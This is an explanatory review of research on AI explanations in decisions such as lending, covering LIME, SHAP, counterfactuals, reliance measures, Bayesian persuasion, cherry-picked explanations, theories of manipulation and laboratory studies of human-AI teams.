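# AI Explanations for Human Partners: Whether They Help People Catch Errors or Steer Them Into Agreement

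## What AI explanations are and how their effect on people is measured

An AI explanation is information given with an AI system's output to tell a person why the system produced it. Explanations accompany advice about loans, medical scans, job applicants and many other matters, usually where a person makes the final decision. An explanation might help that person notice that the advice rests on a bad reason and overrule it, or it might just make the advice look better than it is. Researchers have found both effects, and which one a study finds depends a lot on what it measures.

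Lending is a common test case. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people online to each approve or reject eight loan applications. The study compared no AI help, a recommendation alone, and a recommendation with one of four kinds of explanation. In a similar task in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), participants saw eleven facts about an applicant, including income, loan size and whether there was a credit history, and judged whether the applicant was creditworthy.

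### The forms an explanation can take

The most common kind of explanation in this research is the feature-based explanation, which shows how much each part of the input counted towards the output, such as advice to reject one of these applicants. Two methods for producing these explanations appear often.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME. LIME makes many altered copies of the application, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a weighted sum to those predictions, with the copies closest to the original counting most. The weights in that sum are the explanation, and they describe the model's behavior only for applications similar to this one.

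SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, starts from the model's average prediction and brings in the applicant's features one at a time, noting how far each one moves the prediction. Since the order can matter, SHAP averages each feature's effect over all possible orders. The contributions then add up exactly to the gap between the average and this applicant. If the model puts the average risk of default at 20% and this applicant's at 35%, SHAP might assign 10 of the extra points to low income, 8 to the size of the loan and minus 3 to a clean credit history. (Exact computation is usually too slow, so real tools approximate it.)

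The loan officer would see the result as a ranked list or bar chart. For text, the same weights appear as highlighted words, and for images, as a heatmap that colours the regions that counted most. If the applicant had sent a photograph of a house offered as security, the heatmap might colour the roof.

Other explanations don't show weights. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019) describes a tool that can show a loan officer similar past applicants and how they repaid. Cau and Spano also tested rules, such as "if income is below this level and there is no credit history, reject", and counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have flipped the answer. For example, the system would have advised approval if the income had been higher. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) defines a counterfactual explanation more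 strictly, as a set of inputs such that changing all of them changes the decision but changing only some of them does not.

Fernández-Loría and his co-authors argue that weights cannot show what would have changed a decision. Suppose income and loan amount have the largest weights in a refusal. The weights don't show whether the applicant needed a higher income, a smaller loan, or both, and possibly even both would not have been enough. The weights describe what moved the model's score, but the decision also depends on where the lender puts the cut-off.

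Language models have added two more forms. A narrative explanation is ordinary prose, such as "The applicant's income is low for a loan of this size, and there is no credit history to offset that." A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before or along with its answer. In the loan case, the trace might discuss each of the eleven facts in turn, then their relative importance, and end with a rejection. Both forms are attractive because they are much easier to read than a bar chart of Shapley values. They also call for some caution, because good prose is persuasive whether or not it describes what the model did.

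### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports what produced the system's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person. An explanation can be plausible but completely unfaithful. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a credit explanation that cites "employment stability" when the model never used it. Most people would find that explanation convincing. Checking faithfulness requires experiments on the model, because readers' opinions of an explanation can't establish whether it is faithful.

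An explanation can also be faithful but look wrong. Ribeiro and his co-authors trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it scored 94% on held-out examples. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. This is a ridiculous way to recognise an atheist, and the explanation was useful because it exposed that. A faithful explanation of a bad model should look bad. A method that gave sensible-sounding reasons for the same predictions would have hidden the fault.

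A faithful explanation can still be used to steer people. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank that tells a rejected woman she would have been approved with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a smaller loan. This is true, but the bank leaves out that changing only her recorded gender would have been enough. Steering here means using an explanation to move a person towards a chosen decision, whether or not the reasons given support it. The term covers open persuasion as well as manipulation.

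### Where the hope came from

People have wanted explanations from AI for about as long as they have used it for serious decisions. Martens and colleagues trace this wish to MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s with a substantial explanation component, and then through 1990s work on making sense of neural networks. The name "explainable AI", or XAI, is newer, and people generally credit it to a project at DARPA, the US military's research agency. By then the most accurate models had become too complicated for anyone to read directly. Explanation methods were meant to keep the accuracy and restore some understanding.

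A second source was research on trust in automation. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) draws on an influential 2004 article by Lee and See, who wanted people's trust in a machine to match what it can do. Too much trust leads people to misuse the machine, and too little leads them to ignore it when it would have helped. Showing people the machine's reasons seemed a natural way to correct their trust. Ribeiro and his co-authors argued for this using the example of a model that predicts flu. Their method, LIME, lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against, and a doctor can use their knowledge of flu to decide whether to believe the prediction.

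This hope includes at least three aims. Someone might want to understand the system well enough to predict, say, what it will do with the next applicant. They might want to judge one piece of advice, such as whether a particular rejection is a mistake. Or they might want to correct the system, as an engineer would after seeing the word "Posting" at the top of the list. Success at one aim doesn't guarantee success at another. A loan officer could learn that the model relies mostly on income and still have no idea whether a particular applicant will repay. Martens and colleagues distinguish why the system denied someone credit from why that person is not creditworthy. Explanation methods answer the first question, but the loan officer needs help with the second to catch an error.

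Martens and colleagues also list increased acceptance of the system among the purposes of explanation, which is a normal goal for a vendor. But an explanation that increases acceptance of all the system's advice also increases acceptance of its wrong advice.

### Counting what people do

Reliance means acting on the system's advice, which an experimenter can observe, whereas trust is an attitude. Schemmer and colleagues point out that a customer may distrust a bank adviser but still decide that following the advice is the best option, or trust the adviser in general but turn down one recommendation.

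A common definition of appropriate reliance, given in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), is agreeing with the AI when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting correct advice is underreliance. Error recovery requires the person to reject the wrong advice and also reach the right answer. In a yes-or-no loan decision, rejecting the wrong answer leaves only the right one, but a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis still has to find the right one among many.

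The simplest measures don't account for whether the system is right, so they go up even when people follow bad advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the agreement fraction as the share of final decisions that match the system's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the system's decision.

Schemmer and colleagues wanted something sharper. In their procedure the person first decides alone, then sees the advice, then decides again. This allows two rates:

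- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person started out wrong and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person started out right and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person held firm.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance. Ten used the plain definition, ten used Schemmer's, and two used a third, based on whether the system's influence did good or harm. The same decision can be classified differently depending on the definition. If a participant who would have rejected a good applicant anyway sees the AI recommend rejection and then rejects, that is overreliance under the plain definition but not under Schemmer's, because the advice only confirmed a mistake the person had already made. Schemmer's definition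 seems better for measuring the effect of the advice, but it requires participants to make a first decision without the AI. Many real jobs include no such step, and people who have made a first decision may cling to it, as Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) note in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*. Twenty of the 22 experiments also used participants with no special expertise in the task, which limits how far their results apply to loan officers or doctors.

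### Why asking people is not enough

Many studies ask people whether they trust the system and find its explanations satisfying. This is much easier than measuring behaviour, but the answers are a weak guide to what people do.

Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Everyone received AI advice, and half also saw LIME highlights. Average trust on a seven-point scale was 4.45 without the highlights and 4.40 with them, so a trust questionnaire alone would have shown no effect. But people who started out wrong and received correct advice switched to it 38.9% of the time with highlights and 29.6% without, a difference right at the usual threshold for statistical significance. The rate at which people kept a correct answer despite wrong advice barely changed (69.5% against 71.9%).

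In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who said they relied on the system followed its advice more often. The correlation was 0.425, so stated reliance accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often people did so. Reported reliance tended to be higher among participants who made more use of the explanations and lower among those who made more use of the underlying evidence.

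A bigger problem is that a high score doesn't show whether people were more accurate or more overreliant on the AI. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) compared how participants felt with how they performed. Their scores on a scale of how connected they felt to the AI, which included questions about trust, correlated positively with both accuracy (0.26) and overreliance (0.22). How much participants learned had no correlation with how competent they felt and a very slight negative correlation with how much they enjoyed the task.

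People's sense that they understand an explanation is also an unreliable measure of whether it helps them. In Cau and Spano's loan study, people found counterfactual explanations harder to understand than the other kinds, but counterfactuals were the ones that improved accuracy. Martens and colleagues warn of the opposite case, an illusion of understanding, in which a convincing explanation leaves people sure they understand a model when they don't.

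### Higher accuracy with fewer errors caught

So researchers should measure behaviour. But even the most obvious behavioural measure, the share of final decisions that are correct, can mislead badly. In an invented example, an AI gives 100 pieces of yes-or-no advice, and 80 of them are right. Because there are only two possible answers, rejecting wrong advice always gives the right one.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
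|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 80) | 60 | 72 |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | 8 | 14 |
| Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | 12 | 6 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 72 | 78 |

Accuracy rises from 72% to 78%, so the explanations would look like a success in a study that reported only accuracy. But the share of errors that the person catches falls from 60% to 30%, which makes the person half as useful if their role is to catch errors.

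If the person's habits stay the same but the system gets worse, so that only half of its advice is right, the same explanations do harm. Without them, the person accepts 75% of right advice and rejects 60% of wrong advice, so 67.5% of decisions are correct. With them, the person accepts 90% of right advice and rejects 30% of wrong advice, so 60% of decisions are correct. The explanations break even when the system is right two times in three, because they raise acceptance of right advice by 15 percentage points and lower rejection of wrong advice by 30.

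Schoeffer and colleagues work out the general rule. Suppose a person can't tell right advice from wrong at all and simply accepts a share *a* of it, while a share *p* of the advice is right. The expected accuracy is then

*a* × *p* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *p*).

Accuracy under blind acceptance rises with *a* whenever the system is right more than half the time. With *p* at 80%, every extra ten points of acceptance add six points of accuracy without the person learning anything. In the example, overall acceptance rises from 68% to 86%. Blind acceptance at those two levels would give 60.8% and 71.6% accuracy, so extra compliance alone adds 10.8 points. The person's actual margin over blind acceptance shrinks from 11.2 points to 6.4, so poorer judgement takes away 4.8. A headline accuracy figure would show only the net gain of 6 points.

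Acceptance rates have the same weakness on their own. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes a system that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow its advice two-thirds of the time. Those people could get every decision right if they override only wrong advice, or only a third right if they override only correct advice.

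A stricter standard is complementary performance, in which a person and an AI system together do better than either does alone. The invented loan officer fails it both times, since the system alone would score 80%. Schoeffer and colleagues show that, in general, people who can't tell right advice from wrong can never be expected to beat the system, however much of its advice they accept. Participants in the hotel-review experiment didn't reach complementary performance either. With highlights they got 56.3% right, which was not significantly better than people did unaided.

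The accuracy figures in that experiment also depend on which reviews the experimenters chose. The AI was 86% accurate in general, but Schemmer and colleagues picked the reviews so that exactly half of its advice was wrong, which gave them enough errors to study. A different mix of reviews could have produced different accuracy figures even if people had behaved identically. Separate rates for right and wrong advice don't depend directly on the mix, though people may well become warier of a system that they often see fail.

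The same pattern appears in real data. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding natural-language explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But there was no sign that the explanations helped participants tell good advice from bad when the results were split by whether the advice was right. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

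## Theoretical reasons why explanations might inform or steer

There are four main arguments about how explanations affect people's decisions. One is that an explanation helps if it makes advice easier to check. The other three describe how explanations can sway people without helping them check anything. A provider can pick a convenient explanation out of many true ones, a provider can design the rule that decides what a reviewer sees, and people may respond to being given a reason without examining it. All four could apply to the same person at the same time.

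### Making advice cheaper to check

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's advice. Their main example is a maze. If an AI system says only that the maze has a way out, the person must either solve the maze or trust the answer. If the system also draws the route, the person can check whether it crosses a wall, which is much faster than searching for a route.

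A sensible person may accept wrong advice if checking it takes too much effort. Suppose the advice is wrong 20% of the time, accepting an error loses 10 points, and a check that always catches errors takes effort worth 3 points. Accepting everything loses 2 points per case on average, which is less than the 3 lost by checking, so a sensible person will accept every error. If an explanation reduces the effort of checking to 1 point, checking saves 1 point per case on average, and the same person starts catching errors.

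More generally, checking pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the advice is wrong, *d* is the share of errors the check catches, *L* is what an error costs and *c* is what the check costs. An explanation can lower *c* and ruin *d* at the same time. At a cost of 1 point, the check has to catch more than half of the errors to be worth doing. There is also the work that follows a rejection, since the person still has to find the right answer. If that takes another 6 points, catching an error saves only 4, the expected saving falls to 0.8, and even the cheap check stops paying.

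An AI that is usually wrong can still help people if its answers are easy to check. Fok and Weld imagine an AI system that sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations always let people tell whether it is right. Someone who would get 80% right alone would get 82% with this help, and someone who would get 50% right alone would get 55%.

An explanation can help a person check an AI's answer only if the person knows enough to recognise a correct answer and the available facts settle the question. The facts in a loan file may not settle whether an applicant will repay. Two applicants can have identical files, yet one repays and the other defaults, so no explanation of the file could tell them apart. Checks also often show that an answer is wrong without showing what the right answer is. For example, if an AI's route through a maze crosses a wall,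 the person can reject that route but still doesn't know whether the maze has an exit.

Feature-based explanations rarely confirm an answer. At best they expose a blunder, such as a lung cancer diagnosis that relies on a mark outside the lung. More often the system is wrong for a believable reason. Fok and Weld give the example of a film review that opens with praise and ends by calling the film terrible. A system that labels the review positive can highlight the praise, and a person who reads only the highlights will agree. Highlighting works well when the question is where Einstein was born, because a person can confirm the answer from a sentence in a trusted source that names Ulm.

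Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from earlier studies. In five of them the explanations allowed verification, and in all five the person and the AI system together beat either alone. In 21 of the other 24, the team did not beat both. In the remaining three it did, but it also did so without any explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations when the results were already known, so a sceptic could object that "allows verification" is just a name for whatever worked. The better test is to set the effort of checking in advance and vary it, as Vasconcelos and colleagues did with mazes.

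The argument implies that an explanation's faithfulness hardly matters when judging a single decision. A mathematician might guess a theorem by intuition and construct the proof afterwards. The proof doesn't show how the mathematician found the theorem, but anyone competent can still check it. Similarly, an explanation could be excellent for judging one piece of advice even if it is useless for finding out how the system works.

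### Choosing among true explanations

A single decision usually has many correct explanations. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, show this with one applicant from an Australian credit data set whom a model had refused. One counterfactual method changed only whether the applicant had a bank account, and another changed only the applicant's other investments. A third changed all fourteen features, including sex, and a fourth found no explanation. A lender could get any feature into the explanation by switching methods.

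Researchers call this the disagreement problem, and feature-based explanations have it too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median correlation between two methods' rankings of the same features was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) found that 84% of the practitioners interviewed had run into the problem in their daily work. In the paper's online study, 86% of responses showed people either using an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or not knowing what to do.

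The choice of model can also change the explanation. According to *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026), a tree-based model and a linear model can classify the same people identically but differ on what those people would have to change to be classified differently.

The freedom to choose among explanations is harmless when the people giving and receiving them want the same thing. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) contrast engineers debugging their own model, who want the most revealing explanation, with a bank that has refused a loan and knows the applicant may contest the refusal. The bank has reason to pick the explanation that is least useful to the applicant. It can change the method or its settings, or rerun a method that has a random component until it gets an explanation that suits it. Some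 tools also let the operator list which features may appear, so if the bank leaves sex off the list, no counterfactual explanation will mention it.

Besides hiding discrimination, a firm could choose explanations in order to discriminate or to make money. Goethals and colleagues describe a lender that gives favoured applicants easy suggestions and gives everyone else suggestions they can't act on, so that the explanations discriminate even if the model doesn't. Greene, Martens and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities*, describe how a firm could sell advertising next to explanations. For example, a rejected job applicant might see an advert for a Python course next to an explanation that knowing Python would have led to an interview. The firm would then earn more from some true explanations than from others, and it might add unnecessary features to an explanation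 to attract more advertisers.

Sarpong and Commey rightly object to treating disagreement between explanation methods as arbitrary, because the methods measure different things. Suppose a model's score rises with income *x*, on a scale from 0 to 1, as 1 − *e*^(−5*x*). The score climbs steeply at first and then flattens. For an applicant with *x* = 1, a method that measures the effect of a small change gives income a weight of 0.034, while a method that adds up the effect from zero income gives 0.993. Both are right, because a little more income would barely change this applicant's score, but having no income would reduce it to zero. Sarpong and Commey conclude that disagreement means little until the methods use the same assumptions, and that researchers should report those assumptions.

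This seems correct, but the provider can still steer the applicant by choosing which question to answer, and the applicant probably won't know there was a choice.

Disclosing how explanations are chosen gives limited protection against cherry-picking. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals et al., 2026) defines an explanation as cherry-picked if it isn't the top-ranked one under the provider's own criterion. Its example is a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. If the criterion is fewest changes, the best explanation changes her income to €28,000 and her gender to male. The lender would rather give an explanation with three changes, that she needed an income of €26,000, a permanent job and one more year of age. So the lender announces a different criterion, the smallest total distance after rescaling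 the features. Its preferred explanation then ranks first, with a distance of 1.025 against 1.044. Both criteria are standard, and an auditor who sees only the announced one will find nothing wrong.

Hinns and colleagues also simulated audits on an income data set. A provider claimed that its explanations minimised the number of changes, but secretly avoided any that mentioned sex, relationship or marital status. The first 10 cases were all consistent with the claim, but an auditor with full access would have found 8 inconsistent cases among 100. In a separate test, they paired 100 runs that banned sensitive features with 100 that didn't. In 25 pairs, the banned version needed fewer changes on average, so an auditor using that measure would have preferred the explanations that hid the sensitive features. These results come mostly from one data set and one family of methods, but they show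 that a provider can conceal features without sophisticated cheating. Lakkaraju and Bastani proved a related theorem about explanations that match a model's outputs while leaving out features it uses.

### Designing what the reviewer sees

Suppose the reviewer knows all this and is perfectly rational. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that it is possible to steer such a person even when she knows that someone has designed her information for that purpose. The paper's example involves a prosecutor and a judge, but its numbers work equally well for lending.

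A reviewer has 100 applications, of which 30 deserve approval. She approves an application if she is at least 50% confident that it deserves approval. The vendor of her AI tool profits from every approval, deserved or not. If the tool gives her no information, she is 30% confident in each application and rejects them all. If the tool reveals which applications deserve approval, she approves those 30.

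The vendor can do better with a rule in between. The tool labels all 30 good applications "strong case", along with 30 of the 70 bad ones. Half of these 60 applications are good, so she is 50% confident in each and approves them all.

| What the tool reveals | Approved (of 100) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 70 |
| Everything | 30 | 100 |
| "Strong case" for all 30 good and 30 of the bad | 60 | 70 |

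The last column is worrying because the vendor gets the whole benefit. The reviewer reasons correctly and the tool gives her real information, but she gets no more decisions right than if she had rejected everything unread.

The vendor's influence is limited because a rational person's confidence, averaged over everything she might hear, has to equal the confidence she started with. Here 60% of cases leave her at 50% confidence and 40% leave her at zero, which averages to 30%. The vendor can't raise that average, but it can get the most approvals by giving her just enough confidence to approve in some cases and none in the rest. A more demanding reviewer is harder to exploit. If she needed 75% confidence, the vendor could get at most 40 approvals, and only 10 of them would be bad.

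The result depends on strong assumptions. The vendor must commit to the rule before seeing the cases, and the reviewer must know the rule, share the vendor's starting estimate of 30%, and update her beliefs correctly.

If the vendor could not commit to a rule, it would be tempted to say "strong case" every time. A rational reviewer would expect this, ignore the label and reject everything. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the sender gains at least as much in their model as in any other communication game between the same two people, so the vendor could not get more than 60 approvals in any of them. *Explainable Information Design* (2025) questions whether anyone could credibly commit to a randomised rule. Software may come closer to doing so than a human adviser, since it applies the same rule to every case until somebody changes it. But the reviewer is unlikely to know about the three in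 seven.

If she doesn't know the rule, the vendor can get more than 60% of the applications approved. Suppose she believes that "strong case" is right 90% of the time. The vendor can then attach the label to all 100 applications, and she will approve them all, including the 70 bad ones. So 60% is the most that a vendor can get from an informed and rational reviewer, and real reviewers could do much worse.

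*Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) studies this problem for tools that show a person a few facts about each case. It distinguishes sophisticated readers, who consider why the tool showed those facts, from naive readers, who fill in the rest as if the tool had picked at random. Suppose a third of applicants have only the first of two warning signs, a third have only the second, and a third have neither. The tool truthfully shows that one applicant lacks the first sign. A naive reader now puts the chance of the second sign at one in two, up from one in three. This applicant has neither sign, so the true fact has made the reader's beliefs less accurate overall. A sophisticated reader who knows that the tool always shows a warning sign when there is one would correctly conclude that the applicant has none.

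But selection can also help naive readers. In a simulation with 1,521 homes around Minneapolis, Guo and Spiess had an algorithm choose ten facts about each home for a simulated naive reader. With those ten facts, the reader's loss, a measure of squared error, was 16% of its level with no facts, compared with 24% when the reader saw all 43. The algorithm had the correct answers and was designed to lead the reader to them, so this is the best case for a tool that selects. They note that a designer with other aims could deceive readers by leaving out the most relevant facts, even if every fact shown were true.

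Real explanations are often free text rather than a two-word label, and the reviewer usually has the file open too. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), which treats Bayesian persuasion as a formal model of nudging, acknowledges that writing down the full rule and the exact updates becomes intractable for free text. Prose also mixes statements that a person can check with statements that nobody can. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) suggests that over repeated conversations people stop separating the two, so the checkable statements make the others seem more credible. The model therefore probably can't predict how many bad loans a chatbot would get approved, but it does show that true information and a fully disclosed rule don't guarantee better decisions.

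### Reasons that nobody examines

A famous experiment suggests that people sometimes ignore what an explanation contains, although the arguments so far assume that they pay attention to it. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978), Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz had experimenters ask people at a university copier to let them go first. When the experimenter had five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed if given no reason, 94% if told the experimenter was in a rush, and 93% if given the empty reason "because I have to make copies".

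Accounts of the experiment often leave out the results for the larger request. When the experimenter had twenty pages to copy, 24% of people agreed without a reason, 24% with the empty reason and 42% with the real one, so the empty reason made no difference once the favour was large enough to matter. The experiment was also small, with 120 people across six conditions. In a partial replication in 1985, Valerie Folkes found that people were more willing to agree when the reason was outside the asker's control, even for small favours, which suggests that they were paying attention to the reason.

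Malin Eiband and colleagues tested the idea on an AI system in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). Thirty people, split into three groups, used a prototype food recommender that gave no explanations, real ones or empty ones. The empty explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones. This is suggestive, but the sample is too small to show that the two effects are equal. The study also measured self-reported trust, in a task where a bad recommendation has minor consequences.

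The verification argument can explain part of Langer's result. Letting someone copy five pages takes so little time that it isn't worth considering whether their reason is good, but twenty pages takes long enough to justify a moment's thought. The argument can't easily explain why the empty reason raised agreement from 60% to 93%, since that reason made nothing easier to check. Perhaps people have learned that those who offer a reason usually have a real one. That habit would be sensible with humans but not with explanation software. LIME and SHAP produce an explanation for every output, right or wrong, so the presence of an explanation is no evidence that the advice is correct.

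People also tend to overestimate how well they understand things. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, write out step by step how each one worked, and then rate themselves again. The second ratings were lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth, and found it was stronger for mechanisms than for facts or stories. A loan officer with the same illusion might read a list of weights, feel that the decision now makes sense, and stop checking too early. The experiment also gives some reason for optimism, since the illusion shrank once people tried to explain the devices themselves.

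Martens and colleagues add that hindsight bias may lead people who read an explanation to believe falsely that they could have predicted the output. They also imagine a judge who throws out a plea agreement because the explanation of a risk score lists unstable employment, lack of community support and a criminal record. The judge focuses on these reasons and overlooks that the model predicted a low risk of reoffending.

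### When steering becomes manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what turns steering into manipulation. Two cases help separate their views. In the first, from Martens and colleagues, a bank gives a woman true reasons for rejecting her loan application but leaves out her gender. In a version from Hinns and colleagues, she gets a raise, applies again two years later and receives the loan. The explanation was useful to her, but she lost the chance to contest the refusal. The second case is a benign nudge. A lender knows that its reviewers skim, so it sets its tool to list the best reason against the tool's own advice first, in bold. The reason is accurate, and nobody tells the reviewers why it comes first.

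Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation in *Online Manipulation* (2019) as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people decide. The bank's explanation fits this definition because it works only if the woman can't see what the bank left out. The nudge is less clear. The reviewers can see the bold type but not its purpose, and it makes use of their habit of skimming. Under this definition, the lender could probably avoid the charge of manipulation by telling the reviewers what the layout is for. That remedy seems a little too easy, but requiring it also seems a little too strict, because few people would call the layout manipulative even if the lender never mentioned it.

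Another view, discussed in Robert Noggle's survey *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), is that manipulation bypasses a person's reason. Taken strictly, this view gets both cases wrong. It implies that the bank doesn't manipulate the woman, because she reasons well from true premises, and that the lender does manipulate its reviewers, because bold type works on attention before any reasoning starts. Noggle's own account does better. He treats manipulation as a kind of trickery, an attempt to get someone to make a mistake in what they believe, want, feel or attend to. On this account the bank manipulates the woman, because it wants her to believe falsely that her gender played no part. The lender doesn't manipulate its reviewers, because it wants them to attend to something that deserves attention.

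Michael Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (2022) argues that influence is manipulative if the person exerting it doesn't care whether the method reveals good reasons to the target. On this account, the bank manipulates because it chose its explanation to end the conversation, while the lender doesn't because it chose its layout for revealing a good reason. The account also covers a common commercial practice that is harder to classify under the other accounts, in which a vendor tests ten wordings of an explanation and keeps the one that gets the most acceptances. The vendor doesn't intend to create a false belief and may even publish its method, but it hasn't asked whether the winning wording gives people better reasons.

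Klenk's account seems the most useful of these for explanations, but it depends on motives, which outsiders can rarely see. It also has the odd implication that a vendor who cares only about sales is a manipulator even if the explanations it supplies happen to be excellent.

Kamenica and Gentzkow's reviewer is a hard case for most of these views. The vendor hides nothing, bypasses nothing and causes no false belief, but the tool still gets her to approve 30 bad loans. Someone who objects to this probably objects that the vendor doesn't care whether she decides correctly, which is close to Klenk's complaint.

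Designers use the term "dark pattern" for an interface deliberately built to trick people into acting against their interests. Michael Chromik and colleagues applied the idea to explanations in *Dark Patterns of Explainability, Transparency, and User Control for Intelligent Systems* (2019), using existing categories such as obstruction and forced action. Even when an explanation is accurate, a company might bury it so deep that people give up looking for it, or demand more personal data before showing it.

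Explanations can also have harmful effects that nobody intended or foresaw, which *Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) calls "pitfalls." In the experiment it uses as an example, people watched videos of three robots fetching food across a field of boulders and lava. The robots behaved identically but gave different explanations. One displayed only numbers, which were its estimates of how good each available action was. The numbers had no labels, and the participants didn't know what they meant.

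People trusted the numbers anyway. Participants with a background in AI found this robot the hardest to understand and still judged it more intelligent. Many expected to be able to use the numbers later to diagnose problems, though the numbers couldn't show why one action was better than another. Participants without that background saw the robot as intelligent because they couldn't understand the numbers. The study shows that a designer acting in good faith can create unwarranted trust by displaying real numbers. But it recorded impressions from videos, so it doesn't show that anyone would have followed the robot's bad advice.

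Ehsan and Riedl separate pitfalls from dark patterns by intent, so a pitfall becomes a dark pattern once someone uses it deliberately. A company could make that change without altering its product. For example, its own tests might show that unlabelled numbers raise trust, and it might keep the numbers for that reason. An experiment on its users would give the same result before and after that decision.

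## Laboratory experiments on whether explanations improve joint decisions

By 2020, several experiments had found that people who saw an AI system's advice with its explanation were more accurate than people working alone. This seemed to show that explanations improve decisions. But *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) noted that the AI in these experiments was usually much better at the task than the people were, and would have scored higher without them.

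| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Predicting income category | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging nutrition | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| Predicting house prices (average error) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

In all four tasks, people would have done best by copying the AI every time. An explanation could therefore raise accuracy just by making people copy more often, even if it never helped anyone notice a mistake.

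### Pairing people with an equally accurate AI

Bansal and colleagues wanted a test that people could not pass just by copying the AI. They measured how well people did alone, then selected questions on which the AI was about equally accurate, so that each partner had a fair chance of correcting the other. Their experiments involved 1,626 people and three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, judging whether book reviews were positive, and answering logical-reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

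The comparison group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, either highlighted words for the reviews or a short written justification for the LSAT questions. Some explanations came from the AI and others from human experts. Some gave reasons only for the AI's answer, while others also gave reasons for its second choice.

Every group with AI help achieved complementary performance, meaning it was more accurate than either people or the AI alone. The earlier experiments had not found this. But explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy over showing only the AI's confidence. They often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

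In a pilot study with 150 people and 50 beer reviews, highlighting the words that supported the AI's answer helped slightly when the answer was right and hurt when it was wrong. The effect was weaker when words supporting the other answer were also highlighted, presumably because people then noticed evidence they would otherwise have skipped. Bansal and colleagues therefore tried an adaptive version, which gave evidence only for the AI's answer when the AI was confident and for both answers when it wasn't. This didn't significantly improve accuracy either.

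This is good evidence that explanations can lead people to agree with an AI without judging its advice, because the sample was large and participants could not easily gain by copying the AI. But the comparison group also saw the AI's confidence, so the experiment tested whether explanations improve on a simpler signal of reliability, which is harder than improving on advice alone.

### Making errors easier to check or more costly to miss

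Perhaps the explanations failed because they didn't make the advice much easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) tested the theory that people check advice only when it is worth the effort.

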